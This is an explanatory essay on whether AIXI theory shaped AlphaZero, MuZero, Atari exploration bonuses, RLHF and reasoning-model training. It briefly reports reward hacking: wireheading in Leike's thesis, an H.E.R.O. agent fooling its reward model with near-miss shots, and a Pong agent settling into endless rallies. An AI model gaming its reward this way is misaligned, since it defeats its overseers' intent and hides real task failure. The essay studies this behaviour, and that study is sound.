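Atari games give frequent rewards, and players can succeed at them with fast reactions. Go requires looking far ahead, and Go programs had been stuck at the level of strong amateurs for years. Monte Carlo tree search, the type of planning MC-AIXI also used, had brought a large improvement in 2006. Even so, according to Plaat, experts thought grandmaster level was at least ten years away when AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one.

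AlphaGo combined tree search with two kinds of neural network (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Policy networks suggested promising moves, and value networks estimated who was winning. The policy networks first learned from records of human games, and AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself.

The search uses a rule from the theory of bandit problems, which studies how to divide a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. In a slightly simplified form, each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

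$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the move's average result so far, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N(s) is the number that have passed through the position. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and c sets how much the search explores. Christopher Rosin had worked out in 2011 how to include advance guesses like P in a bandit rule.

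Suppose c is 1.25 and 100 simulations have reached a position. One move has been tried 90 times, with an average result of 0.6 and a network probability of 0.3, so it scores about 0.64. Another has been tried 10 times, with an average of 0.4 and a probability of 0.6, so it scores about 1.08 and the next simulation follows it. A third move has not been tried and has a probability of only 0.01. If its starting value is 0, it scores 0.125, so the search doesn't try it yet. UCT would already have tried it, because its formula gives untried moves an unlimited bonus. Go has up to 361 possible moves, so using the network's probabilities avoids a lot of searching.

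AlphaZero, a successor from 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a single network to reduce this error:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the game's result, z, with the network's prediction, v. The middle term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.3 but the search gives it 60% of the simulations, training pushes that probability towards 0.6. The next search then starts with better guesses and produces better targets for the network. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

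AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. In 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, it won 28 and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network was much better at selecting which positions to examine.

None of the 32 references in the AlphaZero paper is to AIXI, Hutter or Legg. The nearest link is number 32, a 2009 paper by Veness, Silver, Alan Blair and William Uther on programs that learn to judge positions from the results of their own searches. Three of the four published MC-AIXI with Hutter and Ng a year later, but learning from search is closer to AlphaZero than anything in AIXI's formula. Silver and colleagues also cite 2017 work by Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber, who independently trained a network to imitate a tree search that the network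 itself guided. Because another group reached the central idea at about the same time, AlphaZero is unlikely to have depended on anything particular to AIXI.

### MuZero, the closest in form to AIXI

AlphaZero needs the rules of each game to simulate moves, whereas AIXI and MC-AIXI have to learn how their environments work. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which combines tree search with a model it learns from experience. MuZero therefore addressed much the same problem that Veness and colleagues had worked on nine years earlier.

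MC-AIXI and MuZero use different kinds of models. MC-AIXI had to predict every bit of its next observation, which would be hopeless for an Atari screen. MuZero turns recent screens into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, its model predicts the reward and the next hidden state. From each hidden state, the network also estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow, called the value. MuZero trains the whole system to get rewards, values and action choices right. The hidden state doesn't need enough information to redraw the screen, so it can leave out details that don't affect the score.

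MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The best previous agent, which did no planning, had reached 1,921%. Planning mattered most during training, because search results gave the network better targets than Q-learning did. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced search with Q-learning in Ms. Pacman, the program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. A fully trained MuZero still played Atari well with only one simulation per move, and it stopped improving beyond about 100. Longer searches helped much more in Go, possibly because the learned model was more accurate there.

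The MuZero paper has 49 references, none of them to AIXI, Hutter or the universal intelligence measure. It credits the search to Kocsis and Szepesvári, Rémi Coulom and Rosin, and names a 2017 method by Junhyuk Oh, Satinder Singh and Honglak Lee as perhaps its closest precursor. That method also learned a model to predict rewards and values, and planned with a simple search. MuZero learns only one model, so like POMCP it lacks AIXI's mixture of models.

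AIXI could have influenced MuZero without being cited, particularly since Silver co-wrote both the MC-AIXI and MuZero papers. His work on MC-AIXI may have made him more confident that an agent could learn a model and search it at the same time. But he had another source for that idea in Sutton, his doctoral supervisor, who had proposed agents that plan with learned models around 1990, a decade before Hutter published AIXI. MuZero would very probably have been developed at about the same time without the theory.

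## Exploration bonuses derived from a compression algorithm

DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge because it almost never reached the first reward. In 2016 DeepMind researchers got much further by giving the agent a bonus for unfamiliar screens, which they calculated with a compression algorithm that Veness, Ng and Hutter had helped develop. This is probably the clearest case of DeepMind's Atari research using an algorithm from the group that built MC-AIXI.

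### Context tree switching

Context tree weighting (CTW), the predictor in MC-AIXI, treats each tree as a possible rule for the whole sequence, which can make it slow to shift weight to a better tree. A small tree often predicts best at first because it has few counts to fill in, and a larger one may do better once there is more data. But the larger tree's early errors keep its weight low until its later predictions make up for them.

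*Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) averaged over sequences of trees instead of single trees. One sequence might use a tree without memory for the first 1,000 bits and a tree with five bits of memory after that. Context tree switching (CTS) considers far more possibilities than CTW, but its computing time grows at the same rate because it still updates only the nodes on one path. If a single tree is best throughout, the guarantee for CTS is only slightly weaker than the one for CTW. The difference is about 120 bits for a tree with five bits of memory and a sequence of a million bits. On a standard collection of test files, basic CTS produced files up to 7% smaller than basic CTW did, and at worst about 1% larger.

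Hutter was one of the paper's four authors, but it cites neither AIXI nor MC-AIXI. The switching technique came from earlier work on compression and statistics, and Paul Volf had discussed using it inside a context tree in 2002. AIXI's main contribution was probably to lead this group to context trees, since they had needed a predictor for MC-AIXI.

### Counting screens that never repeat

In a small MDP, an agent can explore efficiently by counting its visits to each state and adding a reward bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the count. A state visited 100 times then earns a tenth of the bonus of a state visited once. This method comes with guarantees, but it is useless for Atari games because the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so almost every count is zero and almost every screen looks equally new.

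Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate, the pseudo-count. They calculated it with a density model, a program that gives each possible screen a probability based on the screens it has already seen. Let ρ be a screen's probability before the program trains on it, and ρ′ its probability after the program has trained on it once more. They looked for a count N̂, out of a total n̂, that would explain both probabilities if one more sighting raises the count and the total by 1:

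$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n} \qquad\qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

From the first equation, n̂ is N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the program only counts identical screens, the formula returns the true count. For a screen that makes up 2 of the first 100, ρ is 2/100 and ρ′ is 3/101, so N̂ is 2. A program that recognises similarities between screens can give a high count even to a screen it has never seen.

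Suppose training once on a screen from a familiar room raises the probability the program assigns to it from 0.001 to 0.0012. The increase is small because the program had little left to learn about the screen, and it gives an N̂ of about 5. A screen from a new room goes from 0.000001 to 0.0001, a hundredfold increase, so its N̂ is about 0.01. In their main experiments, Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus at 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.022 for the familiar screen and 0.35 for the new one. Real screens have far smaller probabilities, but when the probabilities before and after training are both tiny, only their ratio matters.

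CTS provided the density model. The researchers shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. A separate CTS predictor for each pixel used up to four neighbouring pixels, above it and to its left, and the screen's probability was the product of all 1,764 predictions. Choosing these neighbours by hand gave each predictor the relevant pixels, which MC-AIXI's trees could not reach in raw images. The researchers called the model "rather impoverished" compared with the best image models of the time, but it learned extremely fast.

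"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" first tests the pseudo-count on Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The program had to estimate how often the chicken had reached the far side, with the cars in different positions each time. Its estimate was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the real count, though it remained a fraction of that count.

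### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps. To earn the first reward, a key, the player has to climb down two ladders, cross a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder. DQN explores by sometimes choosing one of 18 actions at random. The chance of randomly choosing a particular sequence of ten actions is about one in 3.6 trillion, although many sequences lead to the key. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) adds that the game doesn't penalise standing still, so the agent is under no pressure to move on.

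After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without it. Its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, half the number DQN had trained on in 2015. Most published agents had averaged close to zero. One run of the agent with the bonus consistently scored 6,600.

The compression-based bonus accounts for only part of the improvement in scores, because Bellemare and colleagues also changed the target that DQN learns from. DQN normally updates each estimate using its own estimate for the next step, so information about a reward spreads back slowly to earlier moves, and an exploration bonus may fade before it gets far. The researchers therefore mixed in a Monte Carlo target, the total reward that the agent went on to receive. Without it, the agent still explored much more than plain DQN, but its performance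 soon deteriorated. In a later DeepMind experiment on the hardest games, neither change helped much alone, but the two together produced rapid progress.

The bonus also helped on other games. A3C, a newer DeepMind agent, failed to do clearly better than random play on 15 of 60 games, and adding the bonus reduced this to 10. Theory guided the form of the bonus too. J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had proved in 2009 that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/N can lead to too little exploration. When Bellemare and colleagues compared several versions, the one based on 1/√N̂ did best after 200 million frames.

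That theory is about exploring MDPs and has little to do with AIXI. The 2016 paper cites neither AIXI nor MC-AIXI, and it cites a 2013 paper on knowledge-seeking agents by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter only as related work. Its other main source is intrinsic motivation, which means rewarding an agent for learning something. In particular, it draws on Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent for getting better at compressing its past. AIXI explores without an exploration bonus because it plans far ahead, and the bonus is a practical substitute for that planning.

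Other groups were working on the same problem. In 2015, Bradly Stadie and colleagues rewarded Atari agents for reaching situations that a neural network predicted badly. In 2016, Haoran Tang and colleagues gave similar states the same code in a table and counted visits to each code. Exploration bonuses for Atari would have arrived at about the same time without CTS, though progress on Montezuma's Revenge might have taken a year or two longer.

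### How neural networks replaced the compressor

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced CTS with a small version of PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. The theory of pseudo-counts required the density model to train on every screen exactly once and in order, to slow its learning at a set rate, and never to give a screen a lower probability after seeing it again. PixelCNN met only the first requirement. Slowing its learning as the theory required made its predictions worse, so the researchers kept the learning rate constant and shrank the measured changes in probability afterwards. They treated any fall in probability as no change.

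The PixelCNN agent achieved a higher best score than the CTS agent in 52 of 57 games. Its average score was 1,356 on Venture, compared with 82 for CTS, and 15,807 on Private Eye, compared with 8,359. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, CTS led by 3,705 to 2,514. PixelCNN never stopped learning, which broke one of the theory's rules but turned out to be useful. The agent kept receiving small bonuses for events such as entering another room, and these served as milestones that it learned to return to.

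Hutter's students also adopted the idea. In a master's thesis that Hutter supervised, *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Sasikumar (2017) calculated pseudo-counts from the same screen features that the agent used to estimate value. The method needed no separate image model and gave results close to the best of the time. By then the AIXI group was drawing on DeepMind's Atari research as well as contributing to it.

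*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the density model with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other trains to predict those numbers. Its error shrinks on screens like those it has trained on and stays large on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) needs no probabilities, pseudo-count or compression. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally finished the first level.

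*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a different approach, in which the program keeps a list of places it has reached, returns to one of them by restoring a saved state of the emulator, and explores from there. It groups similar screens, so it can count visits directly. Its average score was 43,763, or 666,474 with built-in knowledge about the game. These scores are not fully comparable with the others, because restoring saved states removes much of the difficulty and part of the training lacked the random disturbances that many rival agents faced. A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports beating the human world record of 1.2 million, which required fixing a bug that turned any score above a million into a large penalty.

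DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) surpassed the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It combined RND with a rough count of how often it had met similar situations in the current game, so it kept part of the counting idea. It also used far more experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames, 900 times as many as the 2016 agent needed to average 3,439 points.

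The scores for the first three agents in the table come from Ostrovski and colleagues, who averaged the best results from several runs.

| Agent | Year | How it identifies unfamiliar screens | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | Does not do so | 0 |
| DQN with CTS | 2016 | Pseudo-count from a compression algorithm | 3,705 |
| DQN with PixelCNN | 2017 | Pseudo-count from a neural network | 2,514 |
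| RND | 2018 | Error in predicting a random network | Above the average human |
| Go-Explore | 2019 | Direct count of similar screens | 43,763 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 2019 | Direct count of similar situations | 666,474 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | RND and an approximate count | Above the human benchmark |

### Compress and Control

Compression models may also have influenced how later Atari agents estimate value. DQN learns one number for each action, the average reward that will follow. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, estimated the probability of every possible total reward, or return, over the next 80 steps. Their program sorts past screens into groups according to the action the agent took and the return that followed, and trains a separate density model on each group. To evaluate action a on a new screen s, it uses Bayes' rule:

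$$P(z \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s \mid z,a)\,P(z \mid a)}{\sum_{z'} P(s \mid z',a)\,P(z' \mid a)}$$

Here z is a return. Suppose moving up in Pong has led to a return of 1 (a point won) in 20% of cases, 0 in 60% and −1 in 20%. The density models give the current screen a probability of 0.003 among screens that preceded a return of 1, and 0.001 among those that preceded each of the other returns. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of a return of 1 from 20% to 3/7, with 3/7 for 0 and 1/7 for −1, so the value of moving up is 2/7, or about 0.29.

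With a version of CTS as its density model, the program played Pong almost perfectly. The researchers also tried the same kind of model the way MC-AIXI would have used it, predicting future screens and searching through them. That agent never scored above −14 in Pong, where −21 is the worst possible result, and did no better than random play on Q\*bert and Freeway, despite using far more computation. Small errors in a model tend to build up over a long simulation, and *Compress and Control* avoids this by not simulating anything. The comparison covers only three games, but it suggests that this group did better on Atari without AIXI's planning. Veness and colleagues mention AIXI at the end of the paper and leave any formal connection to future work.

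Three years later Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced distributional reinforcement learning in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their agent, C51, is a neural network that learns the probabilities of 51 possible returns for each action. It greatly improved scores on many Atari games. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that the evidence for this method was mostly experimental and that its theoretical motivation was "comparatively scarce".

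The 2017 paper cites *Compress and Control*, and Bellemare co-wrote both. C51 also divides the range of returns into intervals and learns from later estimates instead of only from completed returns, both of which *Compress and Control* had suggested for future work. Some influence is therefore plausible. But the 2017 paper also cites two papers from 2010 in which Tetsuro Morimura and colleagues estimated the distribution of returns without using compression. Distributional reinforcement learning had enough other sources that it would very probably have appeared without *Compress and Control*, which did not depend on AIXI's formula.

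### Traces in current systems

RND seems to have lasted longest as a research tool. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used it for experiments on Montezuma's Revenge. A link between exploration bonuses and the AI systems that most people use in 2026 is much harder to find. The bonuses were designed for agents that start with no knowledge and rarely meet a reward, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text and can often get some answers right from the start. Developers publish too little about their training to rule out such bonuses, but there is no clear evidence that they use context trees or pseudo-counts. If they do reward novelty, the idea need not have come from AIXI, since Schmidhuber was writing about artificial curiosity in 1991.

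## Training language models by reward

Exploration bonuses are hard to find in current language models, but training by reward is standard. A language model first learns to predict human text. Developers then train it as an agent, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the reply.

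Like AIXI, this agent acts on its whole history. But when it answers a single question, the only thing it doesn't know about its environment is how much reward the finished reply will earn, because each new token is just added to the end of the text. AIXI's mixture of possible environments, the most distinctive part of the theory, is therefore of little use here. Developers instead needed a way to improve a policy by trial and error, and a source of rewards.

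### The policy gradient theorem and PPO

DQN estimates the value of every action and picks the highest. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, using the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;A(s,a)\,\big]$$

J is the expected total reward, θ is the network's weights, and π is the probability of action a in state s. The advantage, A, is how much more reward the action earns than the policy's average from that state. ∇ gives the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest. The agent raises its expected reward by making each action it tried more or less likely, in proportion to the action's advantage.

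Suppose a model gives a good reply with probability 0.2 and a bad reply with probability 0.8, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.2, so the good reply has an advantage of 0.8 and the bad one −0.2. If a single weight sets the log-odds of the good reply, increasing it raises the log-probability of the good reply at a rate of 0.8 and lowers that of the bad one at a rate of 0.2. The average in the theorem is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.16, which equals the rate at which the average reward rises with the weight.

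The agent needs only samples of its own behaviour and their rewards, so the rewards can come from a game, a program or a person's opinion. Ronald Williams published an early version of the result in 1992, and Sutton and three colleagues proved it for MDPs in 1999, the year before Hutter published AIXI.

The theorem gives the right direction only for the current policy. If a program reuses the same samples for several updates, the policy may change so much that the samples no longer describe it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by maximising the average of

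$$\min\big(k\,A,\;\mathrm{clip}(k,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here k is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps k between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The method is known as PPO. With ε at 0.2, its objective increases as a good action's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, but a further rise adds nothing. For a bad action, the objective increases as the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and then stops increasing. If an update moves a probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the full gradient remains to reverse the change.

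The researchers arrived at this formula partly through theory and partly through experiment. The proof behind an earlier method, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), suggested subtracting a penalty for changing the policy. No single size of penalty suited every problem, so TRPO set a hard limit on the change instead. Schulman and colleagues later compared the penalty with clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The best fixed penalty averaged 0.72, clipping averaged 0.82, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. On Atari, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30 of 49 games, but a more complicated method scored higher at the end of training in 28. PPO was appealing largely because it took only a few extra lines of code.

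### Learning from human preferences

For most useful tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes how to learn the reward from people's choices between video clips. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei at OpenAI wrote it with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind.

Their system runs three processes at once. The agent acts and trains on predicted rewards. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person marks which is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model trains to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

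$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the first and second clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 73%. When a person picks the second clip, training narrows the gap between the two predicted rewards. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a probability of winning. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%.

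Once the reward model exists, any reinforcement learning method can train the agent. Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for simulated robots and A2C, another policy gradient method, for Atari. PPO came out a month after their paper.

On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, the same ones as in DeepMind's 2013 paper. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an A3C agent trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing another car. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's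 time.

People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. But the comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

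### The part AIXI played

Leike and Legg both wrote their doctorates under Hutter, but none of the 45 references in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which they wrote with Christiano and others, is by Hutter or about AIXI. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the basic approach of Riad Akrour's group, which learned rewards from preferences on much simpler tasks in 2012 and 2014. Christiano's team described their contribution as scaling this approach up to deep reinforcement learning.

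The paper comes closest to the theory of ideal agents in how it selects clips. Ideally, the system would choose the question whose answer has the highest expected value, an idea for which the paper cites a 2016 workshop paper that Leike co-wrote about agents that accept a penalty to observe rewards. The team left this for future work. They instead chose the clips on which the predictions of several reward models differed most, which on some tasks worked worse than choosing at random.

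Leike finished his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), seven months before the preferences paper. In it he wrote that his goal was "not to increase AI capability" and that neural networks easily outperform approximations of AIXI. He proved several negative results about AIXI, including that its known claims to optimality are either trivial or depend on the choice of prior. He valued the theory as groundwork for safety. One danger he discussed is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. This danger is easy to see in the theory because AIXI takes the reward signal as given and maximises it perfectly. That may have drawn Leike to the question of where rewards should come from, but the 2017 preferences paper cites Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Amodei for such worries.

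Leike described his change of direction in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He came across AIXI around 2012, when nobody knew how general AI would work, and chose theory because it seemed likely to last. DQN and AlphaGo then convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. He found that it had very little theory behind it and that the existing theory implied it shouldn't really work. He still thought AIXI had helped him see where the field was heading, but regretted getting lost in technical details that did not carry over. His account is more credible because it plays down the usefulness of his own doctoral subject, and it agrees with what he wrote in 2016.

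Hutter's circle is more visible in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that Leike and Legg published with others. It cites work on corrupted reward signals and on the alignment of Bayesian agents that learn from whole histories. These citations concern the problem the method is meant to solve, and by then the method already existed.

Christiano had reached the idea separately. In a post about the effects of this research, Christiano (2023) says he first wrote about it in 2015 and contrasts the approach with attempts to specify human values formally. He considered using simulated feedback when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, but Amodei persuaded him to use real people from the start. AIXI theory seems to have shaped Leike's and Legg's interest in the problem but not the solution, which would very probably have appeared at about the same time without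 the theory.

### InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the dispute over acceleration

OpenAI tried the method on a small language model in mid-2017 and found the result unpromising. It worked better on larger models from 2019. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Leike, who had succeeded Christiano as head of the team, was a co-author.

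Contractors first wrote good replies for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's replies to each prompt, and a reward model was trained on the rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, PPO trained the language model to produce replies with a high predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained version. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Models trained only by imitation ranked between the two. The training mostly made existing abilities easier to use, and without a correction it lowered scores on some standard tests.

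ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much the same procedure. It had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to a UBS estimate cited in the discussion under Christiano's post. Christiano and others had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make AI safer, so after it contributed to ChatGPT's success, people argued about whether safety research had sped up commercial AI.

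One critic estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and credited most of this to RLHF. The critic argued that more than a year after GPT-3, Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only capabilities-focused laboratory outside OpenAI to have implemented RLHF. Christiano replied that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and made it easy for many people to try, when few of them had noticed how good GPT-3 was or how much models had improved since. He thought that training the model to imitate good dialogues would have worked almost as well, and that other researchers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially.

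The available evidence was poor. OpenAI had released two similar models in 2022, one trained to imitate highly rated replies and one trained with PPO. Christiano saw a modest difference between them, but the models may also have been trained on different text. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved erratically in early 2023 and had reportedly not had RLHF. Another commenter blamed Bing's behavior on poor training data, since older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Bing did.

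The two sides disagreed less once they used the same units. $10 billion is 2% to 5% of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. He guessed that such an increase would bring general AI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic's figure was 8 to 16 weeks. All of these are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. Even the highest figure is weak evidence about the effect of formal theories of agency, because at most the small share of RLHF that depended on Leike and Legg could be credited to AIXI.

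Both sides were also thinking mainly of chatbots that people would find helpful and inoffensive. Two years later, training by reward began to produce much larger gains in what the models could do.

### Training on checkable answers

A reward model is only an estimate, and agents learn to exploit its mistakes. In the 2019 interview, Leike described an agent in the Atari game H.E.R.O. that aimed at a spider and turned away at the last moment, because the reward model gave it credit for a shot that looked about to hit. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check the answer in place of a reward model.

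The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far this could go with R1, in January 2025. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. A program rewards those with the correct result in the required format. Answer i then gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward and std is the standard deviation within the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. PPO's clipped formula then adjusts the probabilities of their tokens. DeepSeek had introduced this variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in 2024. It saves computation because PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the average reward.

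DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero without giving it any worked examples of reasoning to imitate at this stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check earlier steps, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Because its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, DeepSeek started R1's training with a small set of curated examples, followed by several further stages.

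| Part of the method | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Making better-than-average answers more likely | Policy gradient theorem |
| Subtracting an average reward | Theory, which shows that a suitable average reduces noise without changing the expected direction |
| Clipping changes in probability | Experiments with PPO |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | Practical choice |
| Rewarding only the final result and format | Trial, after rewards for individual steps had worked poorly |
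| Order of the training stages | Trial |

DeepSeek's researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method in MC-AIXI and AlphaZero. It did not help much, because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and they struggled to train a network to judge unfinished answers. They did not claim that search could never work. Their training method, the best-known open one for reasoning models, used neither AIXI's mixture of environments nor its search through possible futures.

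Theory has since helped to correct the method. In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. GRPO also divided by the length of each answer, which penalised long wrong answers too lightly and may partly explain why answers grew longer. Other improvements came from experiments. A team led by ByteDance raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and skipped questions on which every answer in the group earned the same reward. In December 2025 DeepSeek combined both kinds of change in V3.2. It corrected a biased penalty term and made the network use the same internal routes in training as it had when writing the answers. DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on this later training as on the initial training to predict text.

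The formula for the advantage also shows why the method needs a capable model to start with. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one 81% of the time. If the chance is one in 100,000, only about one group in 6,000 does, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem from the others. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, given hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained by reward. Researchers at NVIDIA disagreed, reporting that longer training produced solutions the original model never found.

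Other labs also reached this result. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and Moonshot AI published a method similar to DeepSeek's in the same month as R1. Without the policy gradient theorem, researchers would probably have found a cruder version of the method. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model to imitate them. Mathematically, this is close to a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no average subtracted. The theorem showed how to learn from the wrong answers too, which probably saved time.

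## Compression, universal prediction and language models

Developers train a language model to predict text before they reward it for good answers. Prediction is also half of AIXI, and Hutter has long treated progress in prediction as progress towards general AI, which is why he launched a contest to compress Wikipedia in 2006. If any part of his theory contributed to language models, it was probably the part about prediction.

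### Why good predictors are good compressors

A compressor saves space by giving likely data short codes and unlikely data long ones. The ideal length of the code for a symbol with probability p is

$$-\log_2 p \ \text{ bits}$$

A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits.

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, gets within 2 bits of the ideal length for a whole message. It turns the message into a range of numbers between 0 and 1, with wider ranges for more probable messages. Suppose a model gives the letters A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A gets the range from 0 to 1/2, B gets 1/2 to 3/4, and C gets the rest. To encode BA, the encoder divides B's range in the same proportions, so A gets the first half, from 1/2 to 5/8. In binary, the numbers in this range are exactly those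 that start with 0.100, so the code is 100, with 2 bits for B and 1 for A. A receiver with the same model can repeat the steps to recover the letters.

Better predictions shorten the code. Suppose A usually follows B. If the model gave A a probability of 7/8 after B, encoding A would take only about 0.2 bits, compared with 4 bits if it wrongly gave A a probability of 1/16. Training a language model minimises this same code length, averaged over next tokens, so anyone who trains one is also training a compressor.

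A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding "u" to a text that ends in "q" makes the compressed file 1 bit longer, and adding "z" makes it 6 bits longer, the compressor in effect gives "u" a probability of 1/2 and "z" a probability of 1/64. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used this method in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) to make gzip, an ordinary file compressor, fill in the missing halves of photographs. The method is sound, though the results were mostly noise.

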